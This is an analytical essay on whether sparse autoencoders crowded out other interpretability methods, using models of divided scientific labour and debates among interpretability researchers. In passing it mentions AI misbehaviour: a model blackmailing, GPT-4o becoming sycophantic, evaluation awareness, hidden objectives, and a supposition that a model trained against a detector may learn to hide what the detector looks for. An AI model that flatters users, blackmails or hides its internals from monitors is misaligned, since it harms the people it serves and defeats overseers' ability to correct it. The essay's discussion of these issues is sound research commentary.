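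SAEs were therefore the most popular single topic in interpretability in 2025, but most papers were about something else. One year's count can't show whether interest was rising or falling, or how far SAEs dominated in 2024, when enthusiasm was probably at its height. The count also includes criticism of SAEs, which isn't evidence of their popularity. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* list contains the negative probing study and the finding that SAEs with different seeds learn different latents. Neel Nanda co-authored 12 of the listed papers, so the count also overstates how many people independently decided that SAEs were worth studying.

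Estimates of the number of researchers are rougher. The survey estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers worked on sparse coding, and Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives 30 to 60 for that agenda. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. If the survey and the field-wide estimate are both right, sparse coding accounted for between 8% and 17% of the field.

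That range could easily be wrong. The two sources may not count the same kinds of people, and Arb Research's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information and say they are not specialists in almost any of it. The categories also have loose boundaries. The hidden-objective audit, in which two teams used SAEs, appears under pragmatic interpretability, and the names listed there include Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers. The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), so a change from one year to the next might partly reflect more careful counting.

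The laboratories' own statements are better evidence of concentration. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in its first progress update, in 2024, that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In April 2024, Anthropic (2024) had 17 people on its interpretability team, after hiring 10 in 2023, and described this as a significant fraction of the jobs in the area. A few dozen people at such companies matter more than the same number elsewhere, because they can study models whose internals outsiders can't access.

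Google DeepMind used the equivalent of more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute on Gemma Scope, which shows how committed it was to sparse autoencoders. This demand for compute can't have crowded out linear probes or steering vectors, which need almost no compute and were limited by researchers' time instead. It could have competed with compute-intensive alternatives, such as training models with sparse weights.

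### The case for acceleration

The enthusiasm produced tools that nobody would have built for a minor method. Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia and SAEBench let outsiders, including many critics, study SAEs without training their own. AxBench, the probing study and the unlearning study all relied mainly on Gemma Scope. If Google DeepMind had invested less in SAEs, researchers would have found it harder to identify their flaws.

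Researchers found the weaknesses of SAEs quickly. By March 2025, 17 months after "Towards Monosemanticity", they had documented absorption, composition, missing concepts and dependence on the seed, and other methods had outperformed SAEs on detection, steering and unlearning. Supporters of SAEs did much of this work. Smith and colleagues referred readers to a review by Sharkey and colleagues for a list of SAE problems, and Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson of Anthropic co-wrote that review, as did Nanda and Conmy. The notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a song about interpretability on a Stanford website, include a joke that interpretability researchers do more hand-wringing over methods and small setbacks than researchers in any other part of AI.

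Finding the faults of SAEs quickly is an achievement only if the lessons are useful elsewhere, because a community that had never taken up SAEs wouldn't have needed to discover absorption. Some of the lessons were useful. Parameter decomposition was designed to avoid feature splitting, and Subhash Kantamneni went from the negative probing study to co-leading the work on natural language autoencoders. It is harder to say whether these methods would have come sooner if their developers had skipped SAEs.

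Enthusiasm may also have brought people into the field who would otherwise have worked on something else. When Wiblin interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, he described mechanistic interpretability as having grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. SAEs were not the only reason, but they gave newcomers an easy way to start. To the extent that SAEs attracted new people, the alternatives lost fewer researchers than the number of SAE papers suggests.

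### The case for crowding out

Critics can point out that much of the field spent a year trying to lower reconstruction error without knowing how low it needed to be. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that this error may be a poor guide to success on practical tasks. Researchers could make steady progress in lowering it without having to ask whether another method would work better.

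The late arrival of baseline comparisons is the strongest evidence that the enthusiasm did harm. A difference of means takes minutes to compute, and the 2023 MATS experiments had already shown that it worked well. Researchers could have followed up those experiments without first learning anything about SAEs.

Some of the other opportunities that researchers seem to have missed did not exist yet. Google DeepMind writes that studying reasoning models is now a much easier way to have a large impact than studying SAEs. But models that reason at length before answering only became widely available in late 2024, so nobody could have chosen them over SAEs in 2023. The neuron studies of 2026 relied on AI agents that were also unavailable in 2023. Without those agents, researchers who returned to neurons then might well have found them as confusing as before and given up again.

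In the best-known statement on the question, Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in SAEs. They knew the work well, but they were judging with hindsight. They also wrote that the best justification for the investment had been the hope that SAEs would transform everything else researchers wanted to do with interpretability. A small chance of a very large benefit can justify a big investment, so the failure doesn't show that the decision to invest was bad. A better reason for criticism is that researchers went a year with little information about whether the investment was working.

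By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team was less sure that it could judge crowding. When asked whether ambitious reverse-engineering really was overcrowded, it called the objection fair and said it was "pretty hard to tell". Nanda had suggested to Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability as a whole was probably too popular compared with other safety research. If so, SAEs may have drawn people away from other safety work, and counting interpretability papers would not show this.

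### Models of divided labour

Philosophers of science have studied how a community should divide its effort between rival methods. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher argued that even if every scientist, choosing alone, would reasonably pick the same method as the most promising, the community may do better if some of them work on another. This is because of diminishing returns, as the hundredth person on a project usually adds less than the tenth.

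Suppose 100 researchers can work on method A or method B. If n of them choose A, the chances of success are:

A: 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20))

B: 0.3(1 − e^(−(100−n)/20))

With unlimited researchers, A would succeed 60% of the time and B 30% of the time. Adding the two chances gives the expected number of successes. At the best split, moving one more person makes no difference:

0.6e^(−n/20) = 0.3e^(−(100−n)/20)

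This gives n = 50 + 10 ln 2, or about 57.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 72 | 28 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 57 | 43 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Putting everyone on A wastes effort, even though A is twice as promising. With 57 people, A already has 94% of its maximum chance, and the other 43 do far more good on B. Moving just ten people to B achieves nearly half of the possible gain.

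The last column applies if the methods are substitutes, and it assumes that they succeed or fail independently. A community that needs only one good way to detect harmful requests gains little from a second. The best split then leans further towards A, at about 63 to 37, and raises the chance of success only from 0.60 to 0.68. Crowding out a method does more harm when the methods would answer different questions, as SAEs and probes arguably do.

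Splitting the community also limits the loss if the favoured approach is worse than believed. If A's true maximum were 0.1 instead of 0.6, a community working only on A could expect 0.10 successes, while one split 57 to 43 could still expect 0.36.

These results depend on how quickly returns diminish. If the 20 in both formulas were 200, a hundred people would only get started on either method, and it would be best to put them all on A. SAE research included both kinds of work. Dozens of people designing slightly different activation functions probably ran into diminishing returns, but a project the size of Gemma Scope needed a large team and a lot of compute before it produced anything.

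The model can also represent recruitment. Suppose the community has only 60 members, split 37 to 23, for 0.71 expected successes. If excitement about A then brings in 40 newcomers who all work on A, it raises the total to 0.79 without taking anyone from B, even though the new split is lopsided. If the same 40 people would have joined anyway and divided themselves sensibly between A and B, the total is slightly lower than it would have been without the excitement.

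### Credit and the choice of method

Kitcher pointed out that scientists who want credit may divide themselves between methods quite well without anyone directing them. Suppose everyone who worked on a successful method shares the credit equally. With all 100 researchers on A, each can expect credit for about 0.006 of a success. Someone who leaves to work alone on B is much less likely to succeed but would keep all the credit, and can expect about 0.015. People therefore keep leaving until the split is about 72 to 28, when nobody gains by moving. This split produces 0.81 expected successes, close to the best possible.

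Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets all the credit. Strevens argued that this suits science because a second discovery of the same thing usually adds little for society, so rewards should favour the more promising method more strongly.

Both arguments assume that credit depends on success. But in 2024 researchers could earn credit for lowering an SAE's reconstruction error whether or not SAEs turned out to be useful. This credit did not run out as more people joined, because each new design could improve on the last. Crowding would otherwise have given researchers a reason to look elsewhere, so rewarding lower reconstruction error may have done more harm than the enthusiasm itself.

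### What a stubborn champion does

Kitcher's model assumes that researchers know how promising each method is. Kevin Zollman dropped this assumption in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In Zollman's model, researchers repeatedly try whichever of two methods looks better to them, then update their opinions based on their own results and those of colleagues in contact with them. If everyone hears about every result immediately, a few unlucky early results can turn them all against the better method, and they don't discover the mistake because nobody tries that method again.

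Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped it after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach tissue. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, and it proved correct.

Suppose an established method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time. In ten trials, the new method has a 17% chance of succeeding four times or fewer and looking worse. If everyone then abandons it, the community keeps using the weaker method. A stubborn advocate who runs 100 trials has only about a 2% chance of seeing the new method succeed less than half the time, and can persuade the others to return to it.

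The benefit depends on the champion eventually giving way. Zollman found that either limited communication or strong initial opinions alone could keep both methods in use for long enough. Combined, they kept the community divided for too long, because stubborn people heard too little that might change their minds.

In Kitcher's kind of model, a champion's effect depends on whether they attract followers. When 99 people work on A, one person who insists on B adds about 70 times as much to the expected number of successes as they would by joining the others. But a persuasive champion of A who raises the number of people working on it from 57 to 90 lowers the expected number of successes by 0.12, even if everyone is honest and hardworking.

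*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, questioned how general Zollman's result was. It found that limiting communication helped only when learning was hard, with few researchers, small experiments and methods of nearly equal quality. If the new method in the example above worked 90% of the time, the chance that it would look worse after ten trials would be below one in a thousand, so there would be little need for someone to champion it.

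Whether persistence helped SAE research depends on the question. In AxBench, prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs on steering, a gap large enough for one good comparison to reveal. The delay in finding it came from the lack of such a comparison, and persistence would not have helped. Whether dictionary learning can eventually explain whole models is much harder to test, and a few bad results could discourage researchers too soon. On that question, the field benefited from having people committed to different approaches. In the month that Google DeepMind stepped back, Anthropic published its circuit-tracing method, and Nick Cammarata later returned to neurons after most researchers had given up on them.

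One commenter on Google DeepMind's December 2025 post thought champions had done more harm than good. The commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, blamed interpretability's long dominance on "genius worship", especially of Anthropic's Chris Olah, and called the outcome foreseeable. Many readers disagreed. One replied that some people and ideas matter far more than others, and that the community was right to look for them. The models don't support either side in general. Champions in the models have no special talent, and their effect depends on how many people follow them and how good the evidence is.

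### Proxy tasks and time limits

Google DeepMind's remedy was to test ideas earlier, using proxy tasks and periods of exploration that often last two weeks. Researchers who haven't found a task but want to continue may set another fixed period, though Google DeepMind advises against doing so more than once. It also wants evidence that can be understood without interpretability's own terms. A latent whose examples seem to be about evaluation awareness is weaker evidence than a steering vector that changes how often a model uses blackmail.

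These rules would address the main fault of the 2024 work, its reliance on reconstruction error, but they might also have ended some good projects too early. Google DeepMind gives the example of a team around Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, which began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and explored it for a month or two before finding a direction that seemed to represent the model's assistant character. The team then used the direction in practical tests, such as checking whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end but not very helpful along the way.

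Google DeepMind accepts that this works for Lindsey's team, which has good judgement about what to pursue and is often among the first to look inside a new model. It expects most researchers to need stricter limits. The advice therefore gives the most freedom to a few well-equipped laboratories, where a shared mistake would also do the most harm.

### The defence of curiosity

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the reasoning behind the rules in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He argued that asking how research will have an impact within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. His examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. He felt that much of AI safety had given up on understanding intelligence and settled for modest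 improvements.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind safety researcher who co-wrote the March 2025 announcement, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from modest improvements. Shah thought that methods such as monitoring models' reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody could be sure of that in advance. In Shah's view, if success is neither hopeless nor assured, many separate measures should each raise the odds a little. Shah wanted Ngo to acknowledge that the argument depended on rejecting this view.

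Ngo and Shah were partly talking about different things. Ngo clarified that most of the complaint concerned other areas, such as evaluations and policy work, and regretted dismissing so much as "marginalist". Ngo named mechanistic interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed reliably good, and worried that the pragmatic turn would make it less scientific. Shah thought Ngo was using "engineering" to include much of what most people would call science.

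Another commenter asked whether curiosity deserved so much trust, given that it had also driven the development of AI. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, but that the field later put this aside to improve measurable performance. Similarly, researchers took up SAEs to understand models, then spent much of 2024 improving a score. Much of that year's work was closer to optimisation than to free exploration, so it is weak evidence against open-ended curiosity.

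David Bau, who leads an interpretability group at Northeastern University, defended curiosity with an example from the history of optics (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). In 1600, Venetian glassmakers made spectacles, which greatly extended people's working lives. In Bau's account, Galileo then improved the new Dutch spyglass, showed the Venetian Senate how it could spot distant ships, and, without any practical reason, turned it on the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, because people can now take apart a second kind of intelligence.

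A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he had long wrestled with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The corrected example is closer to Nanda's position, which also allows free exploration in a promising setting. Examples such as Galileo, Newton and Darwin are also weak because we remember the curious people who found something. They don't show how many others spent years on questions that led nowhere, and anyone setting a rule about time limits has to consider both groups.

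In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford (2025) gave a more modest reason for tolerance. He recalled that neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning all went from unfashionable to central, and he worried about driving people away from a topic that later proves important. He wanted the field to stay "creative, chaotic", but he also wanted more concrete successes. In August 2025 he could not point to a case in which interpretability had clearly made AI safer. He noted that when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people found and fixed the problem by studying its behaviour, apparently without looking inside the model.

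### The ambitious alternative

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's SAE work, argued for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published four days after Google DeepMind's post. Gao compares it to finding a bug with a debugger, where a programmer can see at once that several assumptions were wrong, instead of printing out a few values at a time and guessing what they mean. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, while somebody who understands it has a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

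Gao agrees with Nanda that research needs feedback, but thinks ambitious work already gets it from tests. One test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and measures how much performance drops. Another removes everything outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. The strictest versions of these tests give every existing method a score of zero, so researchers must start with weaker ones and make them stricter over time. Gao acknowledges that this creates a bad incentive, because a paper that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than an older paper that met a weaker one.

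*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. A well-known 2022 study explained a simple behaviour with more than two dozen 64-channel attention heads, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because the team trained its own models to have simple circuits, whereas the 2022 study used an existing model. Gao concedes this but expects the methods can be extended to existing models.

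One commenter doubted that the goal made sense. Models contain so much detail, the commenter argued, that being certain of an answer about one would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. Anyone who settles for a good but uncertain explanation is already doing something close to pragmatic interpretability. A supporter answered that simple methods may reach a limit. If developers use a detector to decide how to train a model, the model may learn to hide whatever the detector looks for. Understanding the model might be harder to evade, and would help people correct the cause of the problem.

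*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps. It agrees with the pragmatic side that research needs to be grounded in behaviour and data, but argues that both sides miss something.

The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Google DeepMind wants ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, and its claim is about what the next researcher should do. In the example with methods A and B, that depends entirely on how the other researchers are divided between them. If the split is 90 to 10, the next person does about 27 times as much good on B as on A, but at 57 to 43 the choice makes no difference. Applying this to interpretability requires knowing how many people work on each side, and the survey's figures are too rough for that. It lists 30 to 60 full-time researchers in pragmatic interpretability but only three papers, one of which is Google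 DeepMind's own post.

Google DeepMind's argument that the next researcher should be a pragmatic one is also weaker than when it was made, because Anthropic's team has since moved towards work that could help soon, so two of the largest teams are now heading in the same direction. Nobody had planned a division of labour between the labs either. When a reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, Gao replied that the essay was a personal opinion and did not necessarily represent the OpenAI team.
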